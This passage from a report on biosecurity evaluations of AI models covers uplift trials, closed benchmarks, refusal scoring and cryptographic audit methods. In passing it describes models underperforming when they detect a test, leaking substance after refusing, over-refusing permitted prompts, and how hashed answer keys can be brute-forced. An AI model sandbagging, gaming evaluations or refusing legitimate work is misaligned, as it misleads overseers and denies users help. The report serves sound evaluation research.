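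Participants may also have used the models badly. In the group with models, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But people who used the models heavily did no better at keeping cells alive than people who used them little.

This points to a problem with using the exams to measure how much a model helps beginners. A benchmark question is a very good prompt because an expert has picked out the relevant facts, put them in technical language and left out the distractions. The score therefore shows what the model can do for someone who already knows what to ask. A beginner with a cloudy flask does not know which details matter. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do.

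Task length may also matter. The on-screen trial included one long-form virology test, on which people with models scored 0.534 and people without them scored 0.582, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. The test needed no laboratory work, so poor laboratory skills can't explain why the models failed to help.

Which explanation is right affects how much newer models will help beginners. A better model removes the obstacle if beginners fail because they get bad advice, but it helps much less if they fail because they can't handle the equipment. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they suggest that future trials could find greater uplift. If this is right, Hong and colleagues' result would already be a poor guide to current models. But the evidence is indirect, because the reanalysis only tested the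 models' answers, and nobody used the new advice in a laboratory.

There are signs that lab work still slows people down. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Epoch AI's critique

Before the laboratory trial began, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight AI developers had published about their biological testing. They made three criticisms in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI.

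Most public benchmarks had saturated. Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg trusted low scores more than high ones. They made a partial exception for the Virology Capabilities Test, which was hard and asked about practical laboratory problems. They thought WMDP often read like a science quiz.

Developers also described their other tests in too little detail for anyone to interpret the results. Anthropic, for example, ran a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without Claude Opus 4. It set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the internet-only score. That score was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, but the published account did not say whether a score could exceed 100%. Anthropic could have stated the range of possible scores safely, even though the marking scheme for such a trial may well be hazardous. Ho and Berg doubted that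 safety could explain all the omissions. They knew of nothing that four of the eight developers had published about biological testing.

Lastly, they complained that no developer's tests properly covered manual skill or access to a laboratory. They thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of manual skill, but saw no way to settle the matter without physical trials. They also warned that a trial could overstate the danger if the task was too simple or the organisers supplied a laboratory, and understate it if participants had less time and determination than a real attacker. Hong and colleagues' trial has all of these features.

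Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to switch on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had claimed only that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and the evidence was good enough to support that claim. Someone who wants proof of danger before accepting the drawbacks of protections will conclude from the same tests that Anthropic should have waited.

Test builders have responded partly by making the tests more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. Many older tests use images selected for scientific papers, which may be cleaner and less ambiguous than ordinary results. The new benchmark addresses the complaint about tidy questions, but it still doesn't test physical laboratory skills.

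METR's approach is to run physical trials about twice a year and use them to check what benchmark scores mean. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Time and staff are bigger obstacles than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Companies usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it.

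Testing after release is tolerable only if the company can still act on a bad result, which it usually cannot do with an open-weight model.

### Several stand-ins at once

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, while preparing to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled, well-funded attacker could. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

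For biology, OpenAI chose four tests, covering practical know-how, mistakes in laboratory methods, troubleshooting and attack planning, and added four from SecureBio. Most of OpenAI's four were harmless stand-ins, and only the planning test drew many refusals. The release version of the model scored zero on that test because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model beat the human experts.

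Wallace and colleagues tested whether the retrained model could do more than models people already had, so they didn't have to say what score counts as dangerous. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests it was about equal to o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival, with web browsing. It also did worse than o3 in cybersecurity, where the tests were capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks. They concluded that a release would add only a little to the biological ability already available in open models, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

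Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so their comparison probably erred on the side of caution by overstating how much gpt-oss would add.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. It relied on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below the company's "High" risk threshold, so any mistake in that judgment carried over. The two models could also have similar abilities but pose different risks, because o3 ran on OpenAI's servers behind safeguards, while anyone could remove the safeguards from gpt-oss. The biggest uncertainty is whether on-screen tests overstate what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Adding more tests did not reduce it, because all eight biology tests were on a screen and could share the same error.

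### What a harmless task keeps out of print

Hong and colleagues marked their participants' work by counting living cells and comparing DNA with a harmless reference sequence, so they didn't need a dangerous answer key. They also used harmless materials throughout and kept the five tasks biologically unconnected, so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. These choices let them publish their success criteria, statistics and analysis code.

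The team still asked an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publication, and the board approved publication. Two of the trial's funders were represented on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models tested. The team had registered its main outcome in advance, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the findings, but a board without funders would have been more independent.

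A detailed report of a harmless task can create an attention hazard too. A chart of where beginners drop out shows which steps are hardest, and comparing the groups shows where a model helps. Conversation logs, like other transcripts, are even more sensitive. The closer the task is to making a real weapon, the more of this information applies to the weapon.

Yet Rodriguez and colleagues needed the notebooks and conversations to find that participants had often chosen the wrong DNA. The published success rates alone would have wrongly suggested that nearly everyone had planned correctly. Because the product was harmless, the researchers could also publish the correct choice of DNA pieces. In a trial with a dangerous product, that correction would have given attackers a solved step. Even with a harmless product, the published answer may end up in models' training data and spoil that step for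 future tests.

Wallace and colleagues described their hostile training only in outline and kept the resulting model private. They argued that disclosing the general approach did more good than harm. Their training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, which Li and colleagues had intended to help make models safer.

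## What is gained and lost by keeping the test questions closed?

The owner of a closed test set shares its questions and answers only with approved users. The question writers can cover more dangerous subjects than they could in public, and new models are less likely to have been trained on the questions. But people without access have to trust that the questions are good.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known closed test of risky biological knowledge. Its maker, SecureBio, has built several others. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in documents about their models.

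### Writing the questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team built VCT. They recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. These 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own laboratories. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The team also tested the questions on non-experts with web search and dropped any that the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

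VCT leaves out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous. The rest is standard technique that virologists use every day for beneficial research. There is still reason to keep the questions secret, because they cover the problems on which virologists expect a newcomer to fail without an experienced guide. Together with their answers, they would make a good troubleshooting manual for the hardest parts of the work.

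Test writers leave some things out even when a test is kept private. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which 20 people without a science background used AI models to plan work on a dangerous virus. The marking scheme had 14 items, and its writers deliberately left out several key ones so that the scheme itself would not be hazardous. As a result, a plan could miss an important step without losing marks.

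To get a human baseline for VCT, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from the areas they had named as their specialities. They averaged 22.1% with internet access, as Ho and Berg note. The score is low partly because the recommended format gives no partial credit. A person or model has to judge all of a question's four to ten statements correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time will get a question with seven statements right only 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). At 89% per statement, the score is 44%. This calculation assumes that the statements are independent, which they rarely are, but it shows that a model can double the experts' score by being only somewhat better at each judgment.

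### Who sees the questions?

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, VCT is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The forum also supported the test's development through its work with the AI Safety Fund. Mueller and Donoughe describe three of SecureBio's other tests as non-public: the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and World Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Non-public tests can still be shared outside SecureBio, which has licensed evaluations to several leading developers and has testing contracts with US and European government bodies.

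A developer that runs a test itself needs the answer key to mark it, unless the owner uses something like hashed answers, which let people check a guess without seeing the key. Reflection AI, for example, did its own marking when it ran SecureBio's tests on 13 open-weight models. If SecureBio runs the test, it can keep the key, but it still has to give the model the questions. Testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but a commercial model runs on its developer's servers. They have to send each question there in readable form, and the developer could store it along with the model's reply. A dishonest developer could then train on the questions, using answers from its own experts or from several strong models.

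SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests. When it runs a private test for a developer, it doesn't share the solutions, and it reports only overall scores so that the developer can't work on particular questions. It also puts "canary strings" in its tests, which are runs of characters that should not occur anywhere else. Developers can search their training data for these strings and remove any document that contains one, and testers can search for them online to find leaks. The strings don't help if a developer ignores them or if a copy of the test leaves them out.

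Held-out questions can reveal leaks that the other precautions miss. SecureBio shares some of its questions with no outside organisation, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. A model that scored 70% on the shared questions and 45% on the held-out ones would probably have seen the shared ones in training. A small held-out set can reveal only large leaks, because with 50 questions the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The held-out questions also become less secret whenever testers send them to a commercial model, and SecureBio does not explain in its published practices how it deals with this.

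Test owners can also release new versions. The second version of VCT, from July 2026, has 279 questions. Reflection AI reports that 172 have images, down from 221 in the first version, and 107 do not, up from 101, so SecureBio must have done more than delete questions. New questions limit the damage from leaks but make it harder to compare new scores with old ones.

### Scores since 2025

SecureBio's VCT results, published in April 2025, showed that models had been beating the median expert for over a year. The first was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. Scores have risen a good deal since then.

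| Model | Date | Tested by | VCT score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | SecureBio | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | SecureBio | about 54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | about 61 |
| GLM-5.2 (text questions only) | November 2026 | Reflection AI | 56.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2026 | xAI | 67.4 |

OpenAI's models have clearly improved, but even their scores may not all come from the same questions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, the source of the 61% figure, gives a human baseline of 21.6% instead of 22.1%, so the group may have switched to the second version by then.

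The other companies' results are harder to compare. Reflection AI used only the 107 text questions of the second version. xAI ran the test itself, with its usual safeguards off, and does not state which version it used or whether it included the images. Grok 4.6 may be better at virology than OpenAI's models, or it may have had an easier set of questions. If the test were public, anyone could check by giving the same questions to both companies' models.

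### How precise is a score?

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3%. The team asked the model the same questions at least ten times, and the margin shows how little the score varied between runs. It doesn't show how well the model would do on other questions of the same kind, which is what most readers want to know.

For that purpose, the 322 questions are a sample of all the questions that virologists might have asked. If a model scores *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large.

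- For 52% on 322 questions, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48/322) ≈ 0.028, so the margin is about 5.5 percentage points either way.
- For 65% on 100 questions, it is √(0.65 × 0.35/100) ≈ 0.048, so the margin is about 9 points.

GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the July 2026 version of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions, and SecureBio printed a margin of ± 0.2%. The margin from sampling only 100 questions is many times larger, even though averaging each question's score over many attempts reduces it somewhat. More runs don't help much because they don't add questions.

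With margins this wide, the two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be due to the choice of questions. The same is true of Reflection AI's ranking of open-weight models on the text questions, where GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, Inkling 1T second with 55.5%, and Reflection's own Beam joint third with 52%. Each of these scores has a margin of more than nine points.

A comparison between two models that took the same test is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other too. Calculating the margin of error for the difference between their scores requires the results for each question, which SecureBio keeps from developers for good reason. But SecureBio could do the calculation itself and publish only the margin.

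Some test makers already treat the question as the unit of analysis. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use genome data to monitor pathogens, bases its margins of error on the variation between tasks rather than between runs.

### When a model refuses the test

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more sensitive than VCT. Its questions cover practical work with viruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. Models do not seem any weaker on this subject. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert, and the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested all scored between 48% and 61%.

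But more sensitive questions can lead to more refusals. GPT-5.5 refused almost none of the questions in the pathogen test, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% and Claude Opus 4 over 90%. To compare such models, SecureBio uses a refusal-corrected score, the share of correct answers among the questions a model did not refuse. On this measure, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5.

The correction has a selection bias because models do not refuse questions at random. If a model refuses every question about rye on a baking exam, and rye is the hardest subject, its corrected score comes entirely from the easier questions and is too high. The score can also be too low if a model refuses simple questions because they contain an alarming word.

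This matters more when a model refuses more questions. Suppose a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the other 65 right, for a corrected score of 65%. Its score on the whole test would have been 42% if it knew none of the answers it withheld, and 77% if it knew all of them. For a model that refuses 90 questions and gets six of the other ten right, the range is 6% to 96%. So we can infer almost nothing about Opus 4's knowledge of the whole subject from its corrected score on the pathogen test.

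Comparing two models only on the questions that both answered would be fairer. At the least, a report should give the refusal rate, so that readers can work out the score either way. Reflection AI did this for World Class Bio, where Beam's score rises from 37.9% to 39.8% when refusals are excluded, and its rank among the 13 models rises from eighth to sixth. On VCT and the pathogen test, however, it counted refusals as wrong answers.

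Refusals can also be incomplete. On a protein-design test, GPT-5.5 often declined the task, suggested a safer alternative, and then gave information that largely solved the original problem. On one task, the model scored points even though every run contained a refusal. SecureBio excludes runs that contain a refusal from the corrected score, including any correct answers, so that score can miss some of the information a model provides.

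Testing with the protections off avoids much of this. For the GPT-5.5 assessment, OpenAI switched off the filter that blocks dangerous exchanges but kept the model's trained refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also supplied a "railfree" version with neither. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version meant for launch refused a task about evading the checks on DNA orders, while the railfree version got the highest score the group had recorded on it. Testers who had only the launch version would have missed this ability. A model may also underperform without openly refusing, and correcting for refusals would not reveal that.

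### Testing refusals on purpose

A developer also needs to know whether a model refuses the right requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three levels of risk and recommends who may get an answer at each level.

| Level | Prompts | Who may get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Only specially vetted researchers who check the safeguards |
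| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

Fifteen experts at SecureBio and elsewhere wrote the prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. A model that serves the general public should refuse the 398 prompts in the two riskier groups and answer the rest. Three smaller models vote on whether each response contains the substance of what the user asked for.

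As with *BioDisclose*, the graders do not check whether an answer's content is correct, so BioTIER measures whether a model refuses, rather than what it knows. Both kinds of test are necessary, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show. It beat every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but after its limited release, with safeguards on, it refused only 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts.

Across 52 models, Marshall and colleagues found that refusal rates on the risky prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet also refused almost a quarter of the prompts it should have answered.

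Refusal scores can go out of date within weeks. The team tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%. Companies can change a model's filters without changing its name, so a knowledge test run through those filters could also give different results from month to month.

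Like VCT, BioTIER is closed, and its makers keep a held-out set. But a refusal test doesn't need an answer key, so it is easier to make public. The prompts in *RefusalBench* (2026) come from public databases of drug targets and pathogen proteins, so other researchers can rebuild the test and keep it current. These prompts are probably less varied than ones that experts write by hand. BioTIER's writers made some requests indirect or left out the alarming words, to catch models that react only to vocabulary.

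### Who finds the bad questions?

One result in *BioTIER* shows what readers lose. A single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models answered instead of refusing, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt about it. Marshall and colleagues call the topic "CA-1" and sensibly withhold its name, which would point an attacker to the subject that models refuse least. But the experts may have put a fairly harmless subject in the most dangerous category, in which case the models are right to answer. Readers without access cannot tell whether nearly every developer has missed something important or the benchmark is wrong.

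Answer keys raise the same problem. Each VCT key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with it. When models scored below the experts, it was reasonable to assume the models were wrong. Now that they score far above the experts, a mistake in the key is a more plausible explanation. If 5% of the keys were wrong, a virologist who answered every question correctly would score only 95%.

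Outside readers are good at finding problems such as guessable answers. O'Brien and colleagues could expose them in WMDP because anyone can download its questions. VCT's strict marking makes guessing harder, but the test may have other shortcuts, and only approved users could look for them.

Approved users find some faults. Reflection AI noticed that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which the marking program then treated as missing. It corrected the marking for every model. But the owner decides who gets access. Marshall and colleagues offer their data to organisations with a track record in AI safety research, which may exclude the outside virologist or statistician who would be the best critic.

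Owners can also publish examples, as with the public subset of *BioSecBench-Surveillance*. Ho and Berg note that publicly described biology tests usually come with example questions that outsiders can analyse. These show the style and format, but they are unlikely to include the worst questions because the owner picks them.

SecureBio also runs a public dashboard of all its scores, which covers more than three years and nine companies. Readers might notice a strange result there, but they can't trace it to a faulty question. SecureBio promises to publish corrections, disclose its funding and tell readers when redactions materially affect its conclusions. It says developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from its reports, but not unfavourable results. This matters because some developers pay for the testing. These rules mainly protect against dishonesty, so they do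 less to catch bad questions, which are usually honest mistakes.

A confidential audit would do more to catch faulty answer keys. Virologists with no connection to SecureBio could check a random sample of the questions and publish only the number of keys they dispute. If they checked 60 and found nothing wrong, readers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the keys were faulty.

The case for keeping the questions secret is strong for the pathogen test, because even a list of them could help an attacker. It is weaker for VCT, which covers standard methods and leaves out the most hazardous material. If VCT contains faulty answer keys, they affect comparisons between models less than estimates of each model's knowledge of virology, because every model is scored against the same keys.

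## Can outsiders check a test whose answers they may not see?

A confidential audit requires the public to trust the auditors instead of the test's owner. Cryptography can reduce the need for trust because it lets people confirm certain facts about data they can't read. Researchers have proposed several ways to use it for testing AI models. The proposals differ mainly in who can see the questions, the answers and the model.

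### Hashing the answer key

Anyone who runs a website has a similar problem with passwords. The site has to recognise the right password, but a stored list would be valuable to a thief. So the site stores only a hash of each password, a string of characters that a program calculates from it. The same password always gives the same hash, but there is no practical way to work out the password from the hash. When a user logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

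A thief who steals the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing likely ones until something matches. Salting adds a different piece of text to each password before hashing it, so the thief can't prepare one list of hashes and use it against every account. Slow hashing uses a calculation designed to take a lot of time and memory. The delay is hardly noticeable in a single login, but it seriously hinders a thief making millions of guesses.

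Bricman applied these methods to answer keys in a protocol he called hashmarking, which uses each question as the salt for its own answer.

1. Each expert writes questions, hashes the answers, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way.
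3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers.

A developer can then ask a model the questions, hash its answers and count the matches. Suppose the correct answer to the question about the gummy rye loaf is "sourdough starter". If the model gives that answer, the hashes match and the developer knows it is right. If it answers "longer bake", the developer learns only that this is wrong. The auditor never sees a readable answer either, so there is no central copy of the answer key to steal.

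### How long would the answers stay secret?

Bricman gives settings at which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. At that rate, the time an attacker needs depends on how many answers are plausible.

| Type of answer | Possible answers | One core | 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Any combination of ten statements | 1,024 | 17 hours | 2 minutes |
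| A name from a long list | 10,000 | 1 week | 10 minutes |

These are worst-case times, and on average the attacker finds the answer in half the time. Hashing therefore gives no real protection to multiple-choice tests like WMDP, and very little to VCT's format. Even trying all 10,000 names on the list takes only about 167 core-hours, which costs less than $10 at typical cloud prices.

Slower hashing would give limited protection because it would also slow honest testers, who have to run the same calculation. At one minute per hash, one core would need more than eight hours to mark 500 answers. Whatever the speed, an attacker with 10,000 candidates does 10,000 times as much work per question as an honest tester, so the only way to improve the ratio is to ask questions with a larger number of plausible answers.

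A language model can also shorten the search by ranking the candidates. If the right answer is among its top 50, one core will find it within 50 minutes by checking each candidate against the published hash. Without the hashmark, the attacker couldn't tell which of the 50 was right, so publishing it makes a mediocre model much more useful to him.

Bricman acknowledges this problem but replies that getting an answer from a hashmark only has to take more resources than getting it elsewhere, and that a model which ranks the right answer highly already knows it to some extent. His argument is convincing for facts in textbooks but less so for answers that an attacker could otherwise find only through long trial and error. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023, which shortens the search for the right answer, and nobody can take back hashes already public.

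Even if the test reported only the total score, an attacker could find the correct answers by changing one answer at a time, running the test again and seeing whether the total changed.

### What hashing can't do

Two answers that differ by a single character have completely different hashes. If the experts wrote "sourdough starter", then "a sourdough starter" would count as wrong, and so would the synonym "levain". Bricman therefore wants answers that are "obscure, yet unambiguous", such as the standard name of a chemical. But several experts also have to write exactly the same answer independently, which is most likely when the answer is well known and therefore easier to guess.

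The protocol can't handle answers that need a rubric, because thousands of different sentences could earn the rye question's points for acidity and enzymes. Troubleshooting advice and attack plans also need a rubric, although they are probably better evidence of danger than a chemical's name.

The questions also stay public, so they can draw attention to dangerous topics, which is known as an attention hazard. Bricman suggests adding many harmless questions as decoys, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are about serious dangers, a model could get all of those wrong and still score 90%, while a model that got only those right would score 10%.

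Finally, a developer can lie about the score. Outsiders can rerun the test on a model they have access to, but they can't do this with an unreleased one.

### Sealed hardware

Another approach is to run the test on the model inside a computer that neither side can look into. Some processors can create a "secure enclave", an area of memory that the chip keeps encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

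The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the software running inside and signs the hash with this key. The signed hash is called an "attestation". Anyone who has inspected a program can confirm that the enclave is running it by comparing the program's hash with the signed one.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a full test procedure designed on this basis. The developer and the tester both check the attestation, then send the model and the test to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score, with a signed statement that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. A public log stores the statement. If the developer later runs the model in another enclave for customers, the customers can check that it is the model that was tested.

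Unlike hashmarks, an enclave keeps a weapons test's questions secret and lets a grading program inside it apply a rubric to long answers. The model's answers can stay in the enclave too, so there is no dangerous transcript to protect. But then nobody can read the answers to check whether the grading program made mistakes.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the increase came from not using a graphics chip, since the enclave only about doubled the cost. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam, compared with 58.9% for the original, so an audit of a compressed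 copy can underestimate what the original knows.

Newer graphics chips have enclaves of their own. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot by the UK's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for such tests. The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for secret material. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

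The first pilot with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. Outside testers evaluated one of Google's smaller models without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and without showing Google their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts on subjects that included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

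The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave is supposed to protect its contents unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together, but Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. The evaluators were supposed to be able to confirm that any hidden code could only do calculations and not send data out. Google decided that rewriting the model's code to allow this was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of the code.

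These problems seem fixable. An independent company could host the enclave, and Google could rewrite the code. Model size is a harder problem because the largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. Enclaves have also had security flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the score more credible, but a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the secrets.

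### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea comes from mathematics, and a proposal for nuclear disarmament applies it to physical objects.

Inspectors may want to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, while the country that owns it refuses to reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in the journal *Nature* that inspectors compare the object with a reference warhead by sending neutrons through each one and counting how many reach a set of detectors. Those counts would reveal the design, so the country would first load each detector with a secret starting count that cancels out the pattern. If a real warhead would add 300 to one detector and 600 to another, the detectors would start at 700 and 400. A real warhead would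 then bring every detector to 1,000 and reveal nothing about its shape, while a fake would leave the counts uneven.

The country could try to cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. It therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the object. A set prepared for a fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference warhead, where it would give an uneven pattern. After ten rounds, the chance of cheating successfully is less than one in a thousand.

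The result shows only that the object matches the reference, so the inspectors need other evidence that the reference is a real warhead. For example, they could pick the reference themselves from a missile in service.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to AI benchmarks. The developer publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the test, and produces a proof that a model with this hash gave these answers and got this score. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the weights. A customer can later ask for a proof that a particular reply came from the same model.

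Checking the proof is much quicker than repeating the calculation because it only requires testing equations at a few random points. The developer's software turns every step of the calculation into equations between polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the developer changed any step, the two sides of an equation would differ at almost every one of an enormous number of possible points, so the test would almost certainly reveal the change. Random numbers added to the proof keep the weights hidden.

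### The cost of a proof

South and colleagues' largest language model had only 250,000 parameters, and proving a single token took 2,781 seconds. At that speed, proving one-letter answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions would take 41 days. Later systems are far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a test of one, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for models with about 32 billion parameters and describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which has handled a model with 400.7 billion.

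| System | Parameters | Time to produce a proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues' | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the systems prove different things on different hardware, and FlashProve's model, Llama 4 Maverick, uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token of the reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. If each of WMDP's 3,668 questions took up 1,024 tokens, proving a model's answers to all of them would take a single H100 chip about nine and a half hours. Proving long written answers would take far longer, because the proof would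 have to cover every token.

So cost is no longer a reason to rule out proofs for a short exam, even with a large model. A bigger problem is that the proofs cover a slightly different model from the one people use. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary a little with the hardware and software. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so the developer makes a copy of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's copy chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases and scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. A difference of 1.4 points hardly matters when deciding whether a model is dangerous, but a higher refusal rate in the copy would matter.

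*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the copy by checking random samples of the original model's calculations, within a margin for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a company could skip just under half of the computing work and still pass. Stricter settings are available but require more computation.

Unlike an enclave, a zero-knowledge proof requires the developer to see the test questions in order to run the model and produce the proof, but it can hide them from everyone else. Proofs are therefore a good way for a developer to convince the public of a score, but they don't stop the developer from training on the questions.

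### A correct run of a bad test

None of these methods shows that the test was any good. If the answer key wrongly lists a longer bake as the fix for a gummy rye loaf, a hash, an attestation or a proof will confirm the resulting wrong score as reliably as a correct one. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading company had tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard, then published the best result. A valid proof for each result would not have prevented this. In a weapons test, a developer would be tempted to publish the lowest score. Requiring developers to register every run in a public log before it starts would make this harder.

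A proof also cannot show that the testers used the right version of the model or tried hard enough to draw out its knowledge. A model that underperforms when it detects a test can do so inside an enclave too. Volkswagen's cars emitted less during official tests than on the road, so a proof that those tests had run correctly would have been valid but misleading.

Cryptography can still help outsiders judge a closed test. Before any model takes the test, its owner could publish a hash of all the questions and answers, salted with a secret random number. An auditor who later saw the test could confirm that the owner had not changed the answers after seeing a model's results. South and colleagues suggest that owners could also prove particular facts about a hidden dataset and link those proofs to the same hash.

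Enclaves could do more, because they can run any program that both sides approve. An outside statistician could use one to repeat O'Brien and colleagues' check for guessable answers on a closed multiple-choice test. The program would show a model only the answer options and give the statistician only the score. A score well above chance would reveal a flaw without exposing any questions. An expert would still have to read the questions to find wrong answers in the key.

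## What can governments test behind closed doors that others cannot?

For some subjects, a company can't simply hire an independent expert to read the questions, even under a strict confidentiality agreement. To grade a model's answer about nuclear weapon design, a tester has to know the right answer. In the United States, the people who lawfully know it hold security clearances, and it would be a crime for them to tell anyone without one.

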